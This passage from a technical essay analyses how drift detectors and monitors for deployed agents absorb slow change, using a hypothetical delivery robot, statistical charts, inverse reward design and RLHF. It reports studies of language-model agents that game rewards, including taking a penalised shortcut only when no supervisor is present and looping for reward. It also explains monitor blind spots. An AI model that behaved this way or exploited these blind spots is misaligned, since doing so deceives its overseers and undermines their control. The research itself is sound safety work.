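| ADWIN | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exponentially weighted average of errors | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fisher test on recent and older errors | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The six window-based detectors, which include ADWIN, were within 0.01 of one another on both kinds of change. The adaptive random forest did far better. It combines many decision trees, each with its own drift detector, and replaces trees individually when they start to fail. A poorly timed alarm therefore does little harm, because most of the trees stay in place. But a forest is also a stronger classifier than a single tree, so not all of the gain comes from how it adapts.

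These scores don't show which detector would make the best alarm. Khan and Sadaoui measured the classifier's performance and didn't report detection delays or false alarm rates. A detector that triggers needless retraining may score only slightly lower on their measure. Hinder and colleagues argue more generally that methods based on a model's errors are unsuitable for monitoring, because those errors are only loosely connected to changes in the data and the connection depends on the model. The gradual changes tested were also fairly quick. At one reading a second, a shift over 1,000 examples would take the delivery robot about 17 minutes, compared with three years for the crowding on its route.

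*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) tested six strategies on five standard datasets with artificial shifts, comparing both accuracy and the resources needed for retraining. Retraining constantly on a sliding window was often the most accurate, but it required a great deal of computing and many new labels. Retraining only when ADWIN detected a rise in errors was nearly as accurate and required fewer resources.

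Their own method divides the data into clusters of similar examples, runs ADWIN separately in each, and updates the model only where errors have risen. It reduced retraining effort by up to 75 percent while keeping accuracy competitive. Separate monitoring can also reveal a change that barely affects the overall average. If errors rise by 20 percentage points in a cluster with 5 percent of the data, the overall error rate rises by only one point.

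## How a re-fitted reference absorbs slow drift

A detector that compares each reading with recent ones mostly measures how fast the world is changing, rather than how far it has already changed. Simple algebra shows how much drift the common update rules can absorb. In the calculations below, the world's level rises by $b$ at every step, and each reading is the current level plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is the unit for all distances.

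### The lag behind a steady drift

For an exponentially weighted average with update rate $\lambda$, let $g_t$ be the expected gap between reading $t$ and the reference just before the detector adds that reading. Re-fitting then closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap, and the world moves on by $b$:

$$g_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,g_t + b.$$

The gap stops growing at $g = b/\lambda$, where the two effects balance. If the drift begins at step 0, the gap after $t$ steps is $(b/\lambda)\,[1-(1-\lambda)^t]$.

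With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $b = 0.005$, the gap settles at 0.5 and is within 5 percent of that value after 300 steps. At a threshold of 3, a gap of 0.5 raises the chance of an alarm from 0.27 percent to about 0.64 percent, ignoring the small amount of noise in the reference itself. Over 2,000 steps the world moves 10 standard deviations, and the detector raises about 12 alarms, compared with about 5 in a world that doesn't change. With a fixed reference, the chance of an alarm reaches one half by step 600, and the detector raises about 1,400 alarms in all.

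The drift still shows in the alarm count, which is 12 instead of the expected 5. An unchanging world would produce 12 or more alarms in only about 1 percent of such runs, so an operator who kept count might become suspicious. But if the engineers reset the threshold to hold the alarm rate steady, the excess disappears. Raising the threshold from 3 to about 3.29 brings the rate back to 0.27 percent. A rule like that of Wang and colleagues, which recalculates the threshold from recent scores, would make such a correction automatically.

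The gap, $b/\lambda$, depends on the speed of the drift but not on the total distance. If the same drift went on for 20,000 steps, the world would move 100 standard deviations and the gap would still be 0.5. For half of the readings to set off the alarm, the drift would have to be six times as fast.

The delivery robot's monthly re-fitting works similarly. Suppose crowding rises steadily by three standard deviations over the three years, and each month's reference is the previous month's data. A reading is then, on average, one month's drift (0.083 standard deviations) away from the reference, which raises the expected number of alarms in 10,000 readings from 27 to 28.

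### When the detector re-fits the spread too

Many detectors also re-fit the standard deviation, as random network distillation does when it normalises its inputs. Drift then affects the score twice. It pulls the reference mean along, and it widens the recorded spread, because the reference now mixes older, lower readings with newer, higher ones. With exponential weights, the drift adds about $(b/\lambda)^2$ to the recorded variance, so the standardised gap is roughly

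$$\frac{b/\lambda}{\sqrt{1+(b/\lambda)^2}}.$$

The gap between the current level and the reference mean, divided by the recorded spread, can't exceed 1, however fast the drift. At a drift of 0.03 per step, the gap is 3, but the recorded spread has grown to 3.16. A reading would have to be about 6.5 standard deviations above the current level to set off the alarm, which practically never happens. Once the reference has settled, no constant speed of drift raises the alarm rate above the 0.27 percent of a stable world. The detector can catch the drift only early on, while the reference still consists mostly of readings from before the drift.

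A growing reference never discards a reading, but if the drift was there from the first reading, the original data are a small part of a record that covers the whole drift. Koning and Does (1997), in *Cusum charts for preliminary analysis of individual observations*, worked out the expected gap between a new reading and the running mean in this case. The average position of readings 1 to $n-1$ is $n/2$, so with a drift of $b$ per reading, reading $n$ lies $bn/2$ above the running mean, which is about half the distance the world has moved. They multiply the gap by $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ to allow for the uncertainty of the running mean, which gives $\tfrac{b}{2}\sqrt{n(n-1)}$.

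The spread grows as well. Evenly spaced levels have a variance of $b^2 n(n-1)/12$, and the noise adds 1. Apart from noise, the standardised score is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac{b}{2}\sqrt{n(n-1)}}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{b^2}{12}\,n(n-1)}} \;<\; \frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/12}} \;=\; \sqrt{3} \;\approx\; 1.73.$$

The score approaches 1.73 as the drift continues but never reaches it, so it stays below the usual threshold of 3. The table shows how this affects the alarm rate when the drift is slow enough for the reference to hold hundreds of readings.

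| Distance the world has moved | Expected score, growing reference | Readings that set off the alarm, growing reference | Readings that set off the alarm, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.69% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.28% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.64 | 0.002% | Nearly 100% |

The alarm rate peaks at about 0.7 percent and then falls. Once the world has drifted by 10 standard deviations, the detector raises fewer alarms than it would with no drift. The noise in each reading is as large as before, but it is now only a third of the recorded spread, so it rarely pushes a reading past the threshold.

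A stable period before the drift strongly affects the alarm rate. If the level rises by 0.005 per step after 2,000 stable readings, the alarm rate climbs to about 15 percent some 750 steps into the drift, which is hard to overlook. By step 2,000 of the drift, it has fallen to about 0.4 percent, and an engineer who checked the detector only then would find little wrong.

### Two adjacent windows

Other detectors compare the average of the latest $n$ readings with the average of the $n$ before them. The centres of the two windows are $n$ steps apart, so the averages differ by $nb$ on average. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/n}$. For the expected difference to reach three standard errors,

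$$nb = 3\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{3\sqrt{2}}{n^{1.5}} \approx \frac{4.24}{n^{1.5}}.$$

| Window length | Drift needed, per step | Steps to move one standard deviation at that speed | Readings needed to detect a jump of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0042 | 240 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 0.00013 | 7,500 | 134 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000042 | 240,000 | 424 |

A window ten times as long can detect drift that is about 32 times slower, but takes about three times as long to react to a jump. A drift exactly at the limit sets off the alarm in half of the comparisons, and slower drift does so less often. With windows of 100 readings and a drift at a tenth of the limit, the chance of an alarm is 0.40 percent per comparison, compared with 0.27 percent with no drift. At that rate, the world would still move three standard deviations in about 7,000 steps, which is under two hours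 at one reading a second.

If crowding on the robot's route rises by three standard deviations in three years and the robot takes a reading every second without a break, the formula implies that windows of about 262,000 readings, or three days of data, would be long enough to detect the increase. But the averages of the two windows would differ by only 0.008 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that readings are independent and that nothing else changes, whereas a wet weekend or a school holiday would move the average far more than that. To avoid constant false alarms, the engineers would have to tolerate larger differences, and the detector would then miss the growth in crowding.

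In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues point out that the data needed to detect a difference grow without limit as the difference shrinks, so no detector can rule out misses. They therefore concentrate on controlling false alarms, and add that very mild drifts usually do less harm. This is reasonable for a change that stays mild, but the difference between two neighbouring windows may be a small part of a change that has been under way for years.

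Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that, with unlimited data, a comparison of two adjacent sliding windows misses only patterns that repeat with the length of the window. A steady rise never repeats, so in principle such a comparison can always detect it. But the proof applies to a detector that raises an alarm at any difference. If engineers allow a tolerance for harmless variation, a drift with $nb$ below the tolerance escapes detection even with unlimited data.

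ADWIN, the self-adjusting window of Bifet and Gavaldà, partly avoids the problem because it can grow very long. Suppose the average of a reading between 0 and 1, such as the share of passers-by who step aside for the robot, rises by 0.00001 per reading from the start. With $\delta = 0.01$, ADWIN's limit implies a cut after roughly 10,700 readings, when the average has risen by about 0.11. The averages of two adjacent fixed windows of 100 readings would differ by only 0.001. But ADWIN then discards the readings closest to the conditions at the start. If the drift continues, ADWIN makes further cuts, and each is evidence only of a change since the oldest reading still in the window.

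### Adding up the gaps

Re-fitting keeps the gaps small but can't make them random in sign. In a stable world, readings fall above and below the reference equally often. With a steady gap of 0.5, about 69 percent fall above it. A *cumulative sum* chart, or *cusum*, detects this by adding up the signed gaps. If $y_t$ is the gap at step $t$, the sum for upward changes is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - k),$$

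and the chart raises an alarm when $C_t$ passes a limit $h$. A second sum does the same for downward changes. The *allowance* $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero at each step, so that noise alone seldom takes it to the limit.

With $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$, independent readings from a stable world give about one false alarm in 370, the same rate as a threshold of 3 on single readings. If the level rises by 0.005 per step and the reference follows with $\lambda = 0.01$, as before, then, ignoring noise, the sum passes 8 about 160 steps after the drift begins, when the level has risen only 0.8 standard deviations. By then, the alarm rate of a detector that scores the same gaps one at a time would hardly have changed.

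The reason becomes clear if the allowance is zero and the sum can go below zero. Each re-fit moves the reference by $\lambda y_t$, so the gaps since deployment add up to

$$\sum_t y_t = \frac{\text{distance the reference has moved}}{\lambda}.$$

The sum recovers the starting point that re-fitting removed from the reference. After 2,000 steps of the drift above, the reference has moved about 9.5 standard deviations and the gaps add up to about 950. In a stable world, noise would typically move the sum to about 7 above or below zero.

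For the same reason, harmless drift triggers a cusum too. In the earlier example, the brightness of the robot's camera images typically drifts by three standard deviations in an hour. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the gaps would add up to about 60, compared with about 3 under constant light. Adding a cusum with no allowance would bring back the alarms that engineers re-fit their detector to stop.

A positive allowance reduces these alarms but makes the chart miss slow changes. Any drift slower than $k\lambda$, here 0.0025 per step, leaves a gap smaller than the allowance, so the sum no longer rises on average. At 0.0005 per step, the gap is 0.05. If the gaps are treated as independent, the chart raises an alarm about once in 325 readings instead of once in 370, even though the world moves three standard deviations in 6,000 steps. Koning and Does likewise note that, among their own charts, only those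 without an allowance can detect every departure in the long run.

### Short and long stable histories

A *self-starting* chart estimates the normal mean and spread from the readings it monitors, with no separate calibration period. It updates both estimates after each reading, which makes it the purest form of a growing reference. Statisticians developed such charts for short production runs, where a factory may not make enough of a product to collect a reference first. They are useful here because simulations have measured how well they detect a change after stable histories of different lengths.

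Bourazas (2024) tested a self-starting cusum that Hawkins and Olwell proposed in 1998 in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*. The simulated readings were normally distributed, and their mean jumped permanently after 10 to 100 stable readings. Bourazas set the limits so that a stable process would produce a false alarm every 370 readings on average, then ran 10,000 simulations of each case. The table gives the average number of readings before the chart detected a jump of half a standard deviation.

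| Stable readings before the jump | Delay with allowance 0.25 | Delay with allowance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 289 | 332 |
| 20 | 208 | 281 |
| 50 | 91 | 183 |
| 90 | 51 | 118 |

After only 10 stable readings, the chart takes almost as long to detect the jump as it would take to raise a false alarm if there were no jump, because the growing reference absorbs the new readings. After $m$ readings at the new level, the gap between that level and the reference has shrunk from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 10/(10+m)$, so it reaches the allowance of 0.25 after 10 readings. Without noise, the cusum peaks at about 1, well below the limit of about 8, and then falls. With 100 stable readings, the gap takes ten times as long to shrink and the peak is about 9.7, just above the limit. The average delay in simulations of that case was 46 readings.

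An allowance of 0.5 is as large as the jump, so it cancels the gap from the start. Bourazas warns that large allowances help with big shifts but increase "the risk of absorbing smaller changes". The study also included a Bayesian chart that can start with prior information. When this information was correct and equivalent to only four readings, the delay after 10 stable readings fell from 310 to 266. A small amount of data that the drift can't alter therefore helps a little, though far less than a long stable history.

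In the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) calls the effect shift absorption and notes that it occurs in all self-starting charts. It is worst early on, when each new reading has the most influence on the estimates. Bourazas advises acting quickly on the first signal, because the signal may weaken while the process is still out of control. If a robot's alarm stops without any repair, conditions may therefore still be abnormal.

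### Self-starting charts under a steady trend

All of these simulated changes were sudden, so the full gap between the old and new levels was there from the start of the change, whereas drift widens the gap gradually. Koning and Does simulated both sudden change and drift in samples of 6 to 30 readings, with 10,000 samples for each case. In one case the level rose steadily from the first reading, and in three others it began to rise a third, half or two-thirds of the way through. They set every chart to have a 5 percent chance of a false signal over the whole sample.

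In samples of six with a trend from the start, the self-starting chart that judges each gap separately became less likely to signal as the trend got steeper, and the probability fell towards zero. This is expected given the ceiling of 1.73. A steeper trend makes the noise smaller relative to the recorded spread, so the scores cluster more tightly around a value well below the limit. Koning and Does call this the masking effect. The self-starting cusum was less vulnerable because several moderate scores with the same sign can add up to a signal.

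Koning and Does also designed a cusum for trends. When a trend is present from the start, the expected gap grows in proportion to the number of readings so far, so later gaps are stronger evidence than earlier ones. Their chart therefore multiplies each gap by $\sqrt{n(n-1)}$, which is roughly its position in the sequence, before adding it to the sum. In samples of 12, it was clearly the best of the five charts in all six cases, including two with a sudden jump, and the results for larger samples were broadly similar. However, these were retrospective tests on finished samples of at most 30 readings. A detector that runs for years has to check for an alarm at every step, and without an allowance its sum would eventually cross any fixed limit by chance.

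When a trend is present from the start, every estimate after the first reading includes some of the drift, whether it is a running estimate or one based on the full sample. Koning, in *Model based control charts in stage 1 quality control*, attributes masking to full-sample estimates, which a change can inflate, and writes that running estimates avoid this problem. That is true at the moment of a sudden jump, when running estimates still consist entirely of old readings. But the chart that Koning and Does found most affected by a trend from the start used running estimates.

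In further simulations with 24 readings, Koning found that full-sample estimates worked better when only the level changed, but suitably transformed running estimates worked better when the spread changed too. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect can't tell which estimates to use.

When the noise level is known, no other test of the same gaps can detect a linear trend better than the weighted sum, which Koning and Does derived from the most powerful test for that case. With $N$ readings in total, its expected value reaches three standard errors when the drift is about $10.4/N^{1.5}$ per step. Comparing the averages of two adjacent windows that together hold $N$ readings requires a drift of $12/N^{1.5}$, so the weighted sum can detect drift only about 13 percent slower. The length of the record matters far more, because keeping half as many readings makes the slowest detectable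 drift 2.8 times as fast with either test.

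## Which slow shifts make the designed reward misleading

A longer record makes slower drift detectable, but most slow drift is harmless. Over a few years, the trees along the delivery robot's route grow, shops change their signs and the paint on the kerbs fades, but none of this makes the robot's reward misleading. Identifying the shifts that do requires a more exact definition.

### Shares and gaps

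Divide the robot's situations into kinds, such as quiet dry pavements and crowded pavements where people walk slowly. Let $p_t(k)$ be the share of situations at time $t$ that belong to kind $k$, and let $g(k)$ be the average size of the difference between the designed and the intended reward in that kind. The expected error of the designed reward is

$$E_t = \sum_k p_t(k)\,g(k).$$

A reward-relevant shift is a change in the robot's situations that raises $E_t$. If only the shares change, the error changes by

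$$E_t - E_0 = \sum_k \big[p_t(k) - p_0(k)\big]\,g(k).$$

Drift raises the error when it moves share from kinds with a small gap to kinds with a large one. If every kind had the same gap, even a large drift would leave the error unchanged, because the shares always add up to 1 and the gains and losses would cancel. The error can't rise by more than the share that has moved multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps, so a small drift is dangerous only if some gap is very large.

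Measuring the gaps between the two rewards requires a common zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards are relative, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change any decision. For the robot, both rewards could be set to zero whenever it stands still.

The kinds also have to be narrow enough for each gap to stay constant. Suppose the robot's cameras can't distinguish frail pedestrians from fit ones. When the home for elderly people opens, the kind "two people ahead" may be as common as before, but its gap grows because more of those people are unsteady. A detector that measures only each kind's share would miss this change.

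The table gives one example of each combination of large or small drift with a large or small rise in error. The numbers are invented.

| Change on the route | Share of situations that move | Gap before | Gap after | Rise in expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White street lamps replace orange ones | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A daily market fills the pavement | 50% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| The council adds a few benches | 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
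| A few blind pedestrians start using the route | 1% | 0.1 | 100.1 | 1.0 |

A detector that scores camera images would probably react most strongly to the lamps, which don't affect the reward. In Boult and colleagues' terms, the lamps are a managed novelty, or a nuisance novelty if the scoring penalises the robot for missing them. The detector might not react at all to the blind pedestrians, although a fast, quiet robot could injure them and they raise the expected error as much as the market does.

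### A share that rises by a tenth of a point a day

Suppose that the share of the robot's round made up of situations the designers never considered rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, from zero to 30 percent after 300 days. If the gap is 0.1 in the situations they considered and 2.1 in the others, the expected error rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

The engineers re-fit the detector every week on 1,000 samples, and it compares each week's share with the previous week's. The share rises by 0.7 points a week. When the share is near 15 percent, an estimate from 1,000 samples has a standard error of 1.13 points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 1.60 points, so the weekly rise is only 0.44 standard errors. The engineers would need about 47,000 samples a week to raise that to three standard errors.

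The re-fitted detector is most likely to detect the rise in the second week. The share is then so close to zero that sampling noise is small, and the rise equals about 1.9 standard errors. After that, the noise grows while the weekly rise stays the same.

A fixed reference of 1,000 samples from before deployment contains no unconsidered situations. In the second week, their share averages 1.05 percent, already about 3.2 standard errors above the reference.

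These figures optimistically assume that the detector can recognise an unconsidered situation. If it also classifies 15 percent of ordinary situations as unconsidered, the weekly rise stays below 0.4 standard errors, and the re-fitted detector is unlikely to detect it in any week. With the fixed reference, the rise still passes three standard errors in about the tenth week, when the true share of unconsidered situations is below 7 percent.

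### Lava that spreads slowly

The lava example from *Inverse Reward Design* is a case of a kind with a large gap and, in training, a share of zero. The method infers a range of possible intended rewards from the designed one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of intended weights $w$, given the designed weights $\tilde w$ and the training world $\tilde M$, is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

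$P(w)$ is the probability that $w$ are the intended weights, before anyone sees the designed reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up, over every reward the designer could have written, how well that reward would have done if $w$ were the intended weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate $\tilde Z(w)$ because calculating it exactly would require planning a route for every possible reward.

The robot then draws a set of weights $w_i$ from this distribution and picks the route $\xi$ that does best when each cell $s$ counts at its worst sampled value:

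$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i^{\top}\phi(s).$$

The sampled weights for grass and dirt are roughly similar, because the designer's choice gave evidence about them. The weights for lava vary widely, so its worst value is very low and the robot goes around it.

The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. A robot that took the designed reward literally often drove through lava, but the cautious robot reliably avoided it when one of the robot's features indicated lava.

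In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw readings per cell and no lava feature. It still avoided lava nearly as well when the designer fitted the reward directly to those readings. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

In these tests, the lava was present from the start of deployment. If it spread slowly instead, the method would still work at first. Because $\tilde M$ is a fixed reference, the robot would avoid the thousandth lava cell as strongly as the first, but its detours would get longer. On a large grid with lava cells scattered at random, routes across the map disappear once lava covers about 41 percent of it. The robot must then stop or risk crossing lava.

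Re-fitting would be worse if engineers added recent maps with lava to $\tilde M$ without revising the reward. The calculation would then treat the missing penalty as evidence that lava is safe, because it assumes that the designer considered lava and chose not to penalise it.

This evidence can be strong. Suppose lava is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a penalty of 10 per cell, and the designer can write a reward that either ignores lava or avoids it. If lava is harmless and detours carry no penalty, the designer is equally likely to write either reward. Suppose also that a robot that ignores lava crosses 0.1 lava cells per run on average. If lava is harmful, a designer with $\beta = 1$ would write the reward that ignores it with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 27 percent. Seeing that reward therefore raises the probability that lava is harmless from 50 to 65 percent. Once lava has spread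 enough for the robot to cross 0.5 cells per run, that probability is about 99 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from their model of the designer.

Worst-case planning also has a drawback, which they acknowledge. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases, and most later work has taken this direction.

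In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a person compares candidate reward functions and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes new environments in which the current reward might fail, so that the designer can revise the reward before deployment. In a simplified driving task, this method found harder test cases and improved the reward faster. According to the paper, it works best if the environments available in development include everything the robot will meet later. If deployment is drastically different, the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

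In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot continues to ask a person questions after deployment. It collects environments in batches, asks about each one, and carries the updated probabilities over to the next batch. In small grid worlds, it quickly learned how to treat features that first appeared in later batches. Because each new condition is recorded with a person's judgement of it, the method avoids the false evidence that lava is safe.

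### Why the agent's reward is a poor warning

An agent could instead monitor its own reward and raise an alarm when it falls. But the agent receives the designed reward. If $d(k)$ is the amount by which the designed reward overstates the intended one in kind $k$, the average intended reward is

$$R^*_t = \tilde R_t - \sum_k p_t(k)\,d(k),$$

where $\tilde R_t$ is the average designed reward. In the 300-day example, suppose that the designed reward stays at 1.0 and every gap is an overstatement. The intended reward then falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and nothing in the robot's reward changes.

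*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the premise behind training on an imperfect reward: if it is a good stand-in for the true reward, raising one should also raise the other. Monitoring the imperfect reward relies on a similar premise, that the two also fall together. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) show how much the two rewards can differ. They placed language models in small text-based grid worlds where the agent receives an *observed* reward, while a *hidden* reward measures what the designer wants.

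In one world, a shortcut carries a penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward. In another world, a boat should complete laps but can collect reward by moving back and forth over one tile. Models trained there reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0 out of a possible total of about 50. Training caused this gap, since the world itself did not change.

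Drift could produce a similar gap between observed and hidden reward in an agent that never learns. Suppose an agent always takes the shortcut and earns 40, minus a penalty of 30 if a supervisor is present. If supervisors attend every run in January and none by December, its observed reward rises from 10 to 40 while its hidden reward stays at 10. An engineer who monitored only the observed reward would think the agent was improving.

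### A test for falling rewards

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed a careful test for rewards that do fall. It requires an agent whose policy no longer changes and a set of trusted episodes as the reference. These episodes supply the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the rewards vary and how they move together. The test then computes a weighted sum of the recent rewards $X$,

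$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and raises an alarm if $s$ is too low. The weighting favours steps with little noise. For example, take an episode with two independent steps whose standard deviations are 1 and 10. If both rewards fall by 1, a plain sum falls by 0.2 of its standard deviation, while the weighted sum falls by a full one.

To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw whole episodes at random from the reference, string them into runs of 30 or 50 episodes, and apply the test to each run. They choose the threshold at which 5 percent of these runs give a false alarm. Sampling whole episodes preserves the dependence between neighbouring rewards, which ordinary cusum charts don't account for.

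In simulations of a pendulum, a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, the test's false alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent. When the penalty for movement increased, versions of the test detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. In the pendulum task, a test on the plain average never detected the change, even when the penalty had tripled. Detecting slight changes required a longer stretch of recent episodes. The test can fail when some rewards drop but the heavily weighted ones rise, as happened with a longer pendulum, so the paper recommends running it together with standard tests.

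Because the reference is fixed, a slow decline should eventually trigger the test too, although the changes in the experiments happened at a single point. The test can sometimes detect a change even when the total reward rises. With a shorter pendulum, it responded to drops in reward at a few low-noise steps. So it might detect crowding that slightly changed when the delivery robot earned its reward. But it would not detect a change in the intended reward if the designed reward kept its usual pattern.

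### Leaks and weekly demand

Engineers who look for leaks in water pipes have a similar problem, because the pressure changes constantly for harmless reasons. Water use varies by hour and between weekdays and weekends. *Challenges, Methods, Data* (2024), a survey of machine learning in water networks, found that all the leak detection methods it reviewed are forms of drift detection.

*Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer, 2024) tested drift detectors on leaks in a simulated network based on the old town of Limassol in Cyprus, with 29 pressure sensors read every 15 minutes for a year. The detectors compared two adjacent windows of exactly one week. Each window covers every hour of the week once, so the daily and weekly patterns cancel. With one-day windows, a detector flagged weekends, and seasonal change outweighed the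 leak when windows were two weeks or longer.

Hinder and colleagues later pointed out that engineers can make use of the blind spot of adjacent windows. An engineer who knows which changes are harmless can choose a window length that makes the detector miss exactly those changes. The length has to be precise, since the detector picked up the harmless patterns again when the windows were six and a half days long.

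With one-week windows, the best detector found even the smallest leaks, 7 mm across, within five days. Vaquet and colleagues also tried the more common approach of training a model to predict the pressure and treating large errors as a sign of a leak. This worked reasonably well only for leaks of 15 to 19 mm and was hardly better than chance for small ones, because the model still predicted the pressure well despite them. A designed reward is a poor warning sign for the same reason, since it can stay high after a small change.

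Knowing the harmless patterns removes noise, but it doesn't stop absorption. Each simulated leak stayed the same size. A leak that grew to 19 mm over a year would grow by less than 0.4 mm a week, and comparing two adjacent windows would probably miss it. Vaquet and colleagues kept their prediction models fixed so that slowly growing leaks would remain detectable. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes a detector that retrains after an alarm, in some cases on the next 500 readings. If nobody has repaired the leak by then, the detector learns to treat it as normal.

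### What designers can know in advance

The robot's designers had no list of the changes that would make its reward misleading, whereas a leak is harmful by definition. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding beforehand what matters to a task, because new states of the world can affect the task unpredictably. In their account, regret is known only after the agent has acted. The stronger push in CartPole, which turned out to be harmless, supports the warning.

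The objection holds for the gaps but not for the shares. In the 300-day example, the detector with a fixed reference needed only a record of the tested conditions to raise its alarm, not the size of the gap. A fixed reference does cause false alarms, but designers can reduce them by excluding changes they understand, as the water engineers did with weekly demand. They can check each exclusion against data from a period when nothing was wrong.

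Estimating the gaps themselves is much harder without people's judgements. The equivalent task for classifiers is measuring how a shift affects performance without using labels, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls impossible without further assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that provably flags harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data change.

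*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for gradual shifts. The method matches each new batch of data to the previous one and uses the chain of matches to carry labels forward from the original labelled data. On a simulated dataset that rotated by 2 degrees at each of 100 steps, it tracked the classifier's falling accuracy better than the alternatives. Its possible error grows with the number of steps, so it requests new labels when the carried-forward labels disagree.

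This safeguard would probably fail on the delivery robot's route. The method would match each crowded scene to a slightly less crowded one from the month before, and so on back to June, when hurrying was acceptable in almost every scene. All the labels it carried forward would be "acceptable", and because they agreed, it would not request new ones.

Some fresh judgements make the assumptions unnecessary. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should raise alarms about harmful shifts and ignore benign ones, and tests whether a model's expected loss has risen significantly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels this takes by letting another model label most of the data and using a small set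 of true labels to correct its bias. The monitor compares the average loss since deployment with a fixed baseline, so the baseline can't absorb the drift. But the average responds slowly. If the loss rises steadily from the start, the average shows only half of the current rise.

For the robot, the true labels would be people's judgments of sampled scenes. If 1 percent of scenes involve a blind pedestrian, a reviewer who looks at 300 random scenes has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A kind of scene that occurs once in 10,000, with a gap of 10,000, adds just as much to the expected error, but the reviewer would need to look at about 30,000 scenes to have the same chance of seeing one. People may well learn of the gap for such rare dangers only from an accident.

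## Drift that the agent's own learning causes

In the examples so far, the delivery robot's policy stayed the same while the world around it changed. A robot that keeps learning also changes which situations it encounters, because learning changes where it goes and how it behaves. Suppose it can take either of two streets. On the first, it has to slow down behind people. On the second, people step into the road to let it by, so deliveries are slightly faster. The designed reward counts the minutes saved but not the people in the road, so training gradually moves the robot to the second street.

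Most drift in the world is unrelated to the reward, but the robot learns to seek situations with high reward, even where the reward is wrong. If people would judge two situations equally good, the robot learns to prefer the one for which the designed reward is too high. This causes a reward-relevant shift. If the engineers re-fit the detector to the robot's recent journeys, the new reference will contain more and more situations in which the reward is too high.

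### The penalty on divergence

Most measurements of this kind of drift come from language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The designed reward is the reward model's score, and the intended reward is what people actually prefer. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

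The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the language model as it was before this training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, KL[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\pi$ the model in training. KL is the measure of difference that Zollicoffer and colleagues used in their detector, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of it. The reward model learned from answers that the original model wrote, so its scores are most reliable for answers like those.

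The penalty resembles a novelty detector, with the reference model as the reference and the divergence as the score. But it has no threshold and raises no alerts, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any divergence. It also measures changes in the model's behaviour, not in the prompts that people send.

*GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, gives the policy that maximises this objective:

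$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that people consider two answers equally good and the original model is equally likely to write either, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.25$, the trained model writes the overrated answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the other.

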